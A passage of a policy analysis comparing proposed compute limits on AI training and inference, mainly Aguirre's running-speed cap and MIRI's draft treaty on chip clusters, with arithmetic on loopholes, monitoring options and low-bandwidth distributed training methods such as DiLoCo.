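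- Looking things up. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, let models search their own training data while answering. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, this was worth about five times more pre-training compute. Extra inference to process the search results raised the score of a small Llama model by 10 percentage points.
- Repeated sampling. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who plans to sample many answers should train a smaller model for longer than usual. Each answer then takes fewer operations, so the developer can also get more answers per second under a speed limit.

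Inference substitutes less well for training when problems are hard. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which analyzes a simplified mathematical model, concludes that extra sampling beats extra training only when the task is easy enough and a good scoring method can pick out the best answer. If an AI model almost never produces a correct proof, a thousand attempts may not help much.

Aguirre's speed limit is far too high to prevent the substitution that MIRI measured. Even for the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections, which needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, 1.6 million tokens take 1.3 × 10^18 operations, or about a hundredth of a second of computing at the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. A real model has to write each chain of reasoning one token after another, so it would take much longer and run far below the limit.

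Aguirre's limit on running speed may look tighter than it is because of an error in his essay. He estimates that a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person, assuming that GPT-4 used 560 trillion operations per token. At two operations per parameter, GPT-4 would have had 280 trillion parameters, yet he says elsewhere that current models have at most trillions. His figure for operations per token is probably about a thousand times too high.

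At seven tokens per second, Aguirre's rate for human speed, the 400-billion-parameter model needs 5.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. His limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would therefore allow about 18 million times human speed, whereas he calculates 10,000 to 100,000 times. He also estimates that OpenAI's o3 would have needed about 10^20 FLOP/s to solve the ARC-AGI visual puzzles as fast as people do. If this estimate uses the same figure for compute per token, it is also too high.

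### An earlier treaty with a cap on training alone

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, an earlier draft for a global compute cap, sets no limit on running speed. It would ban developing, possessing or using systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and would regulate those above 10^21. The 400-billion-parameter model would be illegal at any speed. A model developed with 9 × 10^23 FLOP would need to meet safety rules, but its owner could run it on any number of chips.

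The drafters foresaw that people would get more from smaller models, for example through new prompting techniques. They would review the threshold every year and lower it if necessary. This may work against a new technique that everyone uses, but it works less well against a single company with an enormous data center, because a threshold low enough to make that company's model safe would also ban the same model for users with a few chips.

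The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers of large models mostly use numbers with fewer bits. Read literally, this definition might not count most of their training.

### One system or ten copies

A limit on running speed has to specify what counts as one system, because a company usually runs a finished model as many copies, most of which don't interact. Aguirre's limit applies to "an AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)," but the chapter doesn't define "connected." The causal graph implies a functional test, under which two copies belong to the same system if the computations of one could change the output of the other.

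Suppose a company divides 101,000 H100s among ten copies of the 400-billion-parameter model, so that each runs at 10^19 FLOP/s. At first, every copy works for a different customer. No copy's computation can affect another's output, so the company has ten systems, each at a tenth of the limit. It could add 90 more copies, for a total of 10^21 FLOP/s, and still comply.

Then the company gives each of the ten copies a part of one problem. After an hour, one copy reads the ten reports and writes a final answer. Each report took 3.6 × 10^22 operations, so the answer depends on 3.6 × 10^23 operations performed in an hour, or 10^20 per second.

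| Arrangement | Speed of each copy | Speed that counts |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Ten copies working separately | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Ten copies combining results | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Twenty copies combining results | 10^19 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, above the limit |

The causal graph therefore gives a sensible result for this example only if time is measured from when the copies start work. The appendix uses the time between outputs in a series but doesn't specify which outputs belong to the series. If the ten reports belong, the previous output may have come a minute before the final answer. The other nine copies' work is then counted in that one minute, giving a rate of about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 54 times the limit. If only final answers belong, the company can lower the measured rate by waiting. It could run 200 copies for an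 hour, hold back the answer for another 19 hours and report an average of 10^20 FLOP/s. Measuring the highest speed over a fixed window, such as any one minute, would solve both problems.

The exception for human changes is harder to fix. An employee could read the ten reports, rewrite them and pass the new version to the final copy. If the rewriting is a significant change, the ten copies' work is no longer counted. Copying and pasting the reports is presumably not a significant change, but most editing falls between copying and rewriting. The employee would at least slow the system to roughly human speed, which is part of what Aguirre wants.

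A physical connection test would miss most cooperation of this kind. Chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, but copies of a finished model can cooperate by exchanging text. At 10^19 FLOP/s, one copy could produce at most about 12.5 million tokens per second. At roughly four bytes per token, its entire output would need only 0.4 Gbit/s, far below the 100 Gbit/s in the executive order. Aguirre's hardware rules have the same weakness, because they require extra verification for a "high-speed-interconnected cluster" above 10^18 FLOP/s. Two clusters just below that level could share results over an ordinary internet line without triggering this requirement.

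Liability rules would give companies another reason to divide their systems. Aguirre wants developers of the most dangerous AI to pay for any harm it causes, even without proof of fault, but would exempt systems below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than his limits. Ten copies running at 10^19 FLOP/s each might all qualify for the exemption, depending on how regulators set the threshold.

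### What regulators could monitor

No threshold law gives regulators a starting point for counting copies. Ansari found in his 2026 survey that the European and US federal thresholds impose no duties on inference, and neither does the British code of practice.

He then lists twenty ways to govern inference and rates how soon each could be available. Fifteen use technology that major AI providers already offer.

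| Purpose | Already in commercial use | Not yet available |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counting tokens per query; counting reasoning tokens separately; recording the region that served a request; tracing requests to accounts | Classifying workloads by which parts of a model they use; measuring power per query |
| Verification | Signing a model's calls to other software; reporting capability tests; logging sources; showing the model's reasoning | Proof that a query ran in a secure part of a chip; mathematical proof of the computation; a certificate for each output |
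| Enforcement | Licensing access; filtering outputs; restricting regions; limiting request rates; limiting an agent's actions; isolating its tools; shutting a deployment down | None |

The ratings show only that some version of the technology exists. For example, providers limit requests to manage capacity and prevent abuse, but a customer with several accounts may get several allowances, which is another case of structuring. Ansari finds none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs its own models, and his ratings don't cover models on people's own computers.

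Token counts combined with account records would come closest to Aguirre's speed limit. They could show that one customer is running ten copies at once. They wouldn't show whether the copies are working together, although signed records of the calls between them might.

### Ordinary services and private queries

One objection is that ordinary services already use enormous amounts of inference. Google announced in 2026 that its products process 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.2 billion per second, according to mithils3's blog post *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*. If every token took as many operations as it does in the 400-billion-parameter model, Google would be running at about 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times Aguirre's limit. The true figure could be much lower because many of Google's models are probably smaller.

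A test based on common control would add together the computation for all users and might make a search engine illegal. A test based on the causal graph would count each user's computation separately, because one user's question normally has no effect on another user's answer. A customer who receives 100 tokens per second uses about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, roughly a millionth of the limit.

A system may also use a lot of inference because it has a lot to do. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that models now complete larger tasks, which accounts for part of the rise in inference. If twenty copies check different parts of a huge program and combine their findings, they may be replacing a large team of people rather than a larger model. Aguirre's limit would apply equally in both cases. He would probably accept this, since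 he also wants to limit how quickly AI operates.

Aguirre concedes that the limits would become outdated as chips get faster and algorithms improve. His proposed international agency could lower the limits, but he admits that compute might eventually become largely irrelevant and that governments would then have to regulate capabilities or risks directly.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects users much more directly than monitoring a training run. Aguirre replies that only a few large companies would have to do anything, and that inspectors could see only telemetry, meaning automatic reports from the hardware about its use, and not data or models. The reporting software could be open to inspection, so anyone could check what it records.

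This is a good reply for a limit on total speed. If a cluster can't exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, no system confined to it can either, and inspectors don't need to read any queries. But for a larger cluster, or several clusters, the count depends on which copies exchange results, and telemetry about the number of operations doesn't reveal that. Inspectors would need at least a record of which copies communicated. They might also need the messages themselves, to judge whether a person had changed them significantly.

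Under Aguirre's proposed hardware controls, each chip could have a list of the other chips it is allowed to connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster without anyone reading its traffic. This would stop two groups of chips from connecting directly, but not necessarily from sending text to each other through ordinary computers that have no such list.

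## MIRI's draft treaty: chips joined by place, bandwidth or shared work

Aguirre's hardware rules depend on the speed of the links between chips, so two groups of chips that exchange only text can stay outside them. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, would count the two groups together if they work on the same job, even if the link between them is slow. It would also count chips together if they are in the same place or share a fast link. Any one of these connections is enough, whereas the 2023 executive order required a cluster to meet all of its conditions.

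*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) argues that AI much smarter than people could lead to human extinction, and that governments should stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. A technical body would supervise chips and training. The authors say that they are not experts in international law, that their numbers are best guesses and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

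### What the draft bans and monitors

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The main ban applies at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. It would have made it illegal to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

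The separate limit on further training is mainly for existing models. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't take these models back, so people could keep running them but could not change them much. For DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit comes to 2.5% of the original compute. Under the European guidelines, a company can use a third of the original compute to modify a model before it becomes responsible for the modified version.

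The limit applies to each "post-training run," and the definition doesn't specify whether successive runs add up. A developer could try to divide 5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training into five runs of 10^23. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The paper's main text refers to "total training FLOP," so the limit is probably meant to be cumulative, like the European one, and the treaty article should specify this.

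The draft defines a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's parameters, which leaves out the compute that another model uses to write training data. A developer could therefore use a powerful model from before the treaty to write the training text for a new, smaller one. However, for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, and the draft counts data generation as a technique. Inspectors could refuse the older model's text without deciding how many operations to count for it.

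Under the draft, a developer counts either the operations it performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 1.5 × 10^24 operations at 8-bit precision is therefore over the limit, although its 16-bit equivalent is only 7.5 × 10^23.

### Three ways to form one cluster

A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The draft therefore requires every "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared facility under monitoring. Such a cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power:

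16 × 990 trillion = 15,840 trillion 16-bit operations per second

A rack of 72 GB200 chips equals about 180 H100s by Epoch AI's figures, so it is a covered cluster on its own. The draft also gives the limit as 253,440 TPP, the unit used in the export rules. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access allows about 47 times that limit.

Chips count together if any of these is true:

- Place: they are "physically co-located."
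- Bandwidth: the links between separate machines carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total.
- Shared work: they are "networked to perform workloads together."

Suppose a company owns 24 H100s and can arrange them in different ways.

| Arrangement | Place | Bandwidth | Shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One building, no cables between the servers | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 12 in each of two towns, 100 Gbit/s line, separate jobs | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
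| 12 in each of two towns, 10 Gbit/s line, training one model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 12 in each of two towns, 10 Gbit/s line, separate jobs | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Only the place test covers chips that are switched off or in storage, which their owner could connect in an afternoon. Scher and colleagues give three eight-chip servers "residing in the same building" as an example of a covered cluster, which suggests that a building is one place. They don't say whether a campus is. The test also applies regardless of who owns the chips, so two university laboratories with 12 H100s each would together have a covered cluster if they shared a building.

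The bandwidth test covers distant chips that could work together well, whether or not they do so now. An inspector can apply it by looking at the network equipment. The executive order leaves unclear whether to count cables singly or together, but MIRI's draft adds them up, so three 10 Gbit/s cables between two buildings exceed the 25 Gbit/s threshold and make one cluster. This may cover too much, because on a literal reading twenty-six distant machines with ordinary 1 Gbit/s connections could also exceed the threshold.

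The shared-work test is meant to catch a company that deliberately links its chips over a slow connection to avoid the bandwidth test. It sets no minimum speed, but it also doesn't specify the kind of work, so the computers of Folding@home's volunteers would seem to meet it if their graphics processors counted as AI chips.

Another flaw is that the draft defines a covered cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit. Read literally, this makes all the chips in a country one cluster and the three tests unnecessary. The sensible reading is that a set must meet one of the three tests, because the draft elsewhere allows small stocks of chips to stay unmonitored as long as nobody brings them together or networks them.

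Common control is not part of the definition, so a company with 12 H100s in each of ten towns stays outside it if the sites have no fast links and do separate jobs. The draft separately prohibits states from breaking up, hiding or reassigning chips so that a covered set stops being covered. It also prohibits moving small stocks between sites to defeat monitoring. These rules clearly apply to a company that splits an existing cluster, but it is less clear that they apply to one that bought its chips in small lots and never had a cluster.

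### Why 25 gigabits per second

Scher and colleagues wanted a bandwidth limit that ordinary people would not exceed but that would still make it hard to train one model across many small groups of chips. Internet connections outside data centers are generally slower than the 25 Gbit/s limit, so a hobbyist with a fast home connection would stay under it. A limit of 20 or 30 Gbit/s would meet both goals about as well.

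The treaty's limit of 25 Gbit/s is a quarter of the executive order's and a twelfth of the one BIS proposed in 2024. It seriously hinders ordinary data parallelism, the method in Epoch AI's plan for 23 linked sites. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one set of updates is 1,120 gigabits and takes about 45 seconds to send at that speed. Epoch AI's plan allowed a quarter of a second for the whole exchange. A developer that exchanges updates less often can use a much slower connection, and then only the shared-work test applies.

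### How the cluster limit supports the training limit

At 50% utilization, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many at 8 bits.

| Training limit | Time at 16 bits | Time at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 15 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 years | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues use the 8-bit times for 10^22 and 10^24. An owner who keeps their chips outside the cluster definition can pass the monitoring threshold within about two weeks. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Breaking the main ban would take such an owner years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that even a two-year training run would be unprecedentedly long and that someone might notice it. The cluster limit therefore helps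 enforce the training limit, since inspectors don't need to watch chips that are too slow to break it in a reasonable time.

It gives much weaker support to the limit on further training. Sixteen unmonitored H100s can reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 to 146 days, a normal length of time for a patient group to spend on a project. Someone could therefore train a powerful existing model past the limit without owning a covered cluster.

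The cluster limit also counts only arithmetic speed, like the chip rule that Nvidia designed the H20 around. An owner could put 107 H20s in one room and stay just below 253,440 TPP. They would equal 16 H100s for training and, if IFP's estimate of the H20 is right, about 128 for inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters but consider it less important than operations per second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) later proposed a memory limit as well.

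### Finding clusters of 16 chips

A smaller limit gives better protection but is harder to enforce. Intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 H100s from its size and electricity use. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts before cooling, too little to stand out. Scher and colleagues judge that satellites and power monitoring wouldn't help at that size. National authorities would rely mainly on mandatory reports, payments to owners who come forward, sting operations and surveillance of the black market. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

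The draft gives each state 120 days to find and register all its covered clusters. The accompanying plan starts with the largest, because they could be used to break the training ban soonest. It aims to have clusters of more than 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Monitoring the rest could take two years, much longer than the draft's deadline for registration.

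The plan roughly matches these dates to the time a cluster would need to perform 10^24 FLOP at 8-bit precision, which is 117 days for 100 H100s and two years for 16. Clusters between those sizes could finish a banned run well before the search was due to end if their owners kept them hidden. Fifty H100s, for example, would need about 234 days and could finish more than a year before then.

Owners could keep their chips. A large data center could stay where it was under private ownership, with inspectors and cameras inside. Chips from a small cluster might have to move to a larger site, where the owner could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, but it might be for a laboratory with confidential data.

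Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory and would cover the production of high-bandwidth memory. States would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. Factories that the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. States would have to make only "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone is collecting loose chips, because Scher and colleagues expect few to remain once the clusters are registered. The draft would not require a register of every chip sale.

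### Better algorithms and home computers

Even perfect control of chips would not stop people from finding ways to train the same model with less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, near the low end of the range Barnett cites. To keep the same protection, the technical body would have to cut the cluster limit at the same rate:

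| Years after the start | Limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 |

According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A limit of 0.2 in the fourth year would therefore cover many home computers. None of the plan's search methods works for single chips, so enforcement would fail even if the public accepted such a rule.

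MIRI's draft would restrict the research that produces better algorithms, whereas the other laws and proposals mostly respond to such algorithms by lowering a threshold. The restrictions would cover methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or make it much cheaper to train, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

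The treaty also restricts some training methods that make scattered or ordinary hardware more useful. *Article VIII*, from an earlier version, restricted all distributed training methods and any "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware." The narrower November draft restricts distributed methods that would allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds. A researcher who wants to train a small medical model on a laptop is probably safe under the newer wording, but officials now have to judge what a method would make possible or why someone designed it.

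Consumer hardware can also count toward the cluster limit, because the definition of an AI chip may include hardware not designed for AI that people can effectively repurpose. This closes the gap that American export rules left for gaming chips. It also means that an internet café or a game studio might have a covered cluster without knowing it, since between 48 and 160 ordinary PCs could equal 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition to an annex that doesn't exist yet.

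The research restrictions are the most controversial part of the draft, as MIRI recognizes. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But a new approach to AI might need only a few people and some ordinary computers. The draft also borrows from a 1946 American law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. Whether that law is compatible with free speech is still unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it.

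Scher and colleagues reply that restricting only hardware or only research would let AI keep improving through the other. This seems right given their aim. Without the research restrictions, their cluster limit would last only a few years, so someone who rejects those restrictions has little reason to support the limit as a long-term measure.

Unlike Aguirre's proposal, the draft does not cap running speed. People could keep running existing models, on the assumption that none of them is dangerous enough to need a limit on use. Inspectors would check that monitored chips were not training anything new, and the technical body could limit the bandwidth between those chips, since inference usually needs much less than training. Scher and colleagues warn that if someone trains a dangerous model before the treaty begins, governments will have to control inference too, which would be more intrusive.

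### Whether 16 chips is too few

Some readers of the proposal object that 16 chips is far too low. The largest training runs have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s at 50% utilization would need about 2,000 years to perform that many 16-bit operations. These runs have not caused a catastrophe. If governments wanted such a run to take at least 50 years, and allowed for algorithms ten times as efficient, they could set the limit at:

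16 × 2,000 ÷ (10 × 50) = 64 H100s

MIRI answers that the treaty would ban training at 10^24 FLOP rather than 5 × 10^26. This threshold is 500 times lower, which cuts the training time from 2,000 years to four, or to two if developers train at 8 bits. A cluster of 64 H100s could reach it in six months to a year. The tenfold allowance for better algorithms would be used up in about 25 months if algorithms improved threefold each year, so it could last 50 years only if the research restrictions worked extremely well.

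This answers the arithmetic, but the disagreement is now about the training limit. If 10^25 FLOP were safe, a limit of 160 H100s would give the same two to four years of protection, and many more laboratories could work without inspectors. MIRI says nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take and that its low limit is deliberately cautious. It expects one or two years to pass before any agreement takes effect, and expects that 10^24 FLOP will train a more capable model by then. It also admits that even a limit of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble.

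The limit may also be too high. If someone discovered how to build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, a single H100 at full 16-bit speed could do it in about 28 hours, and no rule about clusters would help. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the proposal, notes that 16 is twice the number MIRI's leaders had called clearly safe in their book. Scher and colleagues say that governments may have to reduce the limit to eight.

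The remaining argument for a limit of 16 is that it would affect few people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many. MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Laboratories with slightly more chips would bear much of the burden, although the technical body could approve exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

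### Proving that scattered chips work together

Suppose a developer rents 20 small offices in different towns and puts 16 H100s in each. Each office has a 1 Gbit/s internet connection, so their combined bandwidth is at most 20 Gbit/s. No office exceeds the limit, and the offices don't count as one cluster under either the place test or the bandwidth test. If the 320 chips could train one model without losing time to the slow connections, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days at 16-bit precision.

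The draft clearly forbids this. The offices are "networked to perform workloads together," so they form one covered cluster that the developer should have declared. The run also breaks the training ban, which applies wherever the chips are. The draft therefore has no loophole here like the one created by the executive order's location condition.

An inspector who enters one office, however, sees two servers that anyone may own. To show a violation, she has to prove that they exchange data with other sites and that the exchange serves a shared training run. The owner can say that the machines are training a small, legal model, which 16 H100s can do. Encryption can hide the contents of the traffic, and the servers may hold no record of where the other offices are. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also says that a regulator who finds one part of a distributed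 run may be unable to prove that it belongs to the whole.

Monitoring would prove that the offices work together, but the draft requires continuous monitoring only at covered clusters. The inspector must therefore find other evidence of the shared work before continuous monitoring is required.

International inspectors with credible information about a violation could request a surprise visit, known as a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council would have to approve it unanimously. The United States and China are the council's first members, so either could block a visit to its own territory. After approval, the inspected state would have 24 hours to open the site. Officials could meanwhile watch the building and search departing vehicles, but they couldn't see someone deleting files inside. A country wouldn't have to accept more than 20 such visits a year, so checking all 20 offices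 would use up the allowance.

National police are in a better position, because the cap applies only to challenge inspections. They could search several offices on the same day and compare the software and saved copies of the model. Payment records might show that one company rented all 20. An employee could also report the project, and the draft offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. But these methods work only if someone already suspects that the offices are connected.

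The draft lets governments assume that anyone who develops AI without permission and beyond the training limits is aiming for superintelligence, but it has no similar presumption that separate groups of chips belong together. BIS's remote-access rule comes closer, with its presumption against exporters when a data center won't disclose enough about its customers. MIRI could add a presumption that sites exchanging large amounts of data during training form one cluster unless their owner shows otherwise. That would help only after inspectors had found two of the offices, and it would require innocent owners to explain what their computers were doing.

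## Training over slow links and the memory limit added in 2026

MIRI's draft treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by a fast link or working on the same job. Its bandwidth test assumes that chips training one model need a fast link, which was true of nearly all large models until recently. In ordinary training, as Transformer describes it, the chips share an update after every batch of data. Newer methods let groups of chips train separately for many steps before exchanging anything. The groups still produce a single model, but a bandwidth test may count them as separate clusters.

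### How much data the groups exchange

Suppose several groups of chips each hold a copy of a model with 10 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers. Each time a group shares its update, it sends:

10 billion × 16 bits = 160 Gbit

If a training step takes 10 seconds, the average link speed depends on how often the groups exchange updates and how many bits they use for each number.

| Exchange | Data sent | Time between exchanges | Average speed |
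|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 160 Gbit | 10 seconds | 16 Gbit/s |
| Every 100 steps | 160 Gbit | 1,000 seconds | 0.16 Gbit/s |
| Every 100 steps, 4-bit numbers | 40 Gbit | 1,000 seconds | 0.04 Gbit/s |

A model with 100 billion parameters and the same step time would need ten times these speeds. Exchanging data at every step would take 160 Gbit/s, which is above both the 100 Gbit/s limit in the 2023 executive order and MIRI's 25 Gbit/s limit. Exchanging once every 100 steps would take only 1.6 Gbit/s, far below either limit. A slow link is therefore no longer evidence that two groups are doing separate work.

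The averages apply only if data flows continuously. If the groups in the second row stopped training during each exchange, a 0.16 Gbit/s line would take 1,000 seconds to carry the update, and the chips would be idle half the time. To avoid this, the groups need either a faster line or a way to keep training while the data is being sent.

### DiLoCo and its successors

The best-known low-communication method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, explain how it works. All groups start with the same parameters, and each trains its own copy on different data for a set number of steps. The groups then calculate:

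combined update = average of (starting parameters − parameters after training)

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two groups change it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo instead combines the 0.08 with the average differences from earlier rounds to decide how far to move the parameter, which produces a much better model. All groups then continue from the new value.

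The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs slightly from that of ordinary training. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's developers trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Quality also falls as the number of groups rises. Going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same quality.

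Later versions of DiLoCo reduce peak bandwidth and waiting. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the groups don't need a fast connection to handle short bursts of data. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) lets a central program combine updates from whichever groups are ready, so one slow or broken group doesn't hold up the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* requires the groups to agree only approximately at first, which also reduces waiting, but it was tested only on models of up to about a billion parameters.

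Decoupled DiLoCo can also combine different generations of chips in one run. This makes older hardware more useful and weakens any rule that applies only to the newest chips.

### What developers have trained this way

Google's tests provide the most careful comparison. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Eight groups using Decoupled DiLoCo produced a model that averaged 69.8% on seven text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. The method also performed about as well as ordinary training at 9 billion parameters, in a test that used much less data.

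Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the work, adds that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, well below every bandwidth limit discussed so far. Using a simulation of a larger setup with eight data centers, the team estimated that the method would need 0.84 Gbit/s instead of 198 Gbit/s.

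Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, which one organization coordinates across several sites, from decentralized training, which uses computing power contributed by a community and has no central coordinator. Google's run was distributed, so a test of common control would count its sites together, but the same test would miss a run by unrelated volunteers.

The best public evidence on decentralized training comes from three models that contributors trained over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares them with models that other developers trained in ordinary data centers. The last column below shows scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four choices per question, so guessing gives about 25%. The compute figures are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, except those for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B.

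| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data center | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% |
| K2 | Data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
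| LLaMA-2-70B | Data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

INTELLECT-1 did worse than the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, and Consilience scored no better than guessing, although its developers were still training it. Kryś and colleagues caution that the early projects were mainly meant to show that training over the internet was possible, so their scores are weak evidence of how good such models could become.

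Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU with 57% of the compute. It scored lower on some tests, such as HellaSwag, where it got 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models had different training data, which could account for much of the difference in either direction. Matching LLaMA-2 is evidence that the method works at this size, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so the result doesn't put Covenant-72B near the best models of 2026.

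At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, about 17 of them in an average round. In each round, a participant trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, had needed about eight minutes to exchange updates for every 38 minutes of training. Much of the improvement came from compression. Participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes in each round and saved the rest for later.

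The link speeds that Lidin and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with these times. Their compression settings imply that each participant's update is about 16 Gbit per round, so downloading updates from 19 others at the stated 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The numbers roughly fit if they meant megabytes, which would make the links eight times as fast, or 4 Gbit/s.

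Link speed could matter under MIRI's draft, because its bandwidth test adds up the participants' links. Twenty participants with 0.5 Gbit/s each have a total of 10 Gbit/s, below the 25 Gbit/s limit. With 4 Gbit/s each, they have 80 Gbit/s and count as one cluster whatever they are doing. The shared-work test would cover them at either speed.

Covenant-72B also poses less of a challenge to the draft treaty than it first appears, because every participant would have had a covered cluster of its own. The treaty's limit is equivalent to 16 H100s, and each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which together are about as fast as 18 H100s. INTELLECT-1 is a better example of the gap. Its participants had eight H100s each, half the limit, and only their shared work would have made them one cluster.

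### How far training over the internet can grow

Covenant-72B used about half the training compute that MIRI's draft treaty would allow and about a twentieth of the European threshold. The largest training runs have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth is unlikely to limit training over the internet any time soon, because developers can combine several ways of reducing it. It expects them to have more trouble collecting enough chips, and compares their networks with two existing ones:

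- The volunteer project Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. In 100 days, a network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, around the level of GPT-4.
- Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy enough AI hardware for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

These comparisons suggest that the largest training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, a range too wide to be very useful. The Bitcoin figure is also about money rather than existing AI hardware, since Bitcoin-mining machines can't train models.

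Epoch AI estimates that decentralized training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade, because large companies can afford more efficient data centers and have little reason to train over the internet.

Recent growth supports this caution. Training compute rose eightfold from INTELLECT-1, whose technical report appeared in December 2024, to Covenant-72B in March 2026. That is about fivefold a year, no faster than the growth in compute for the leading models. But two runs are too few to establish a new trend.

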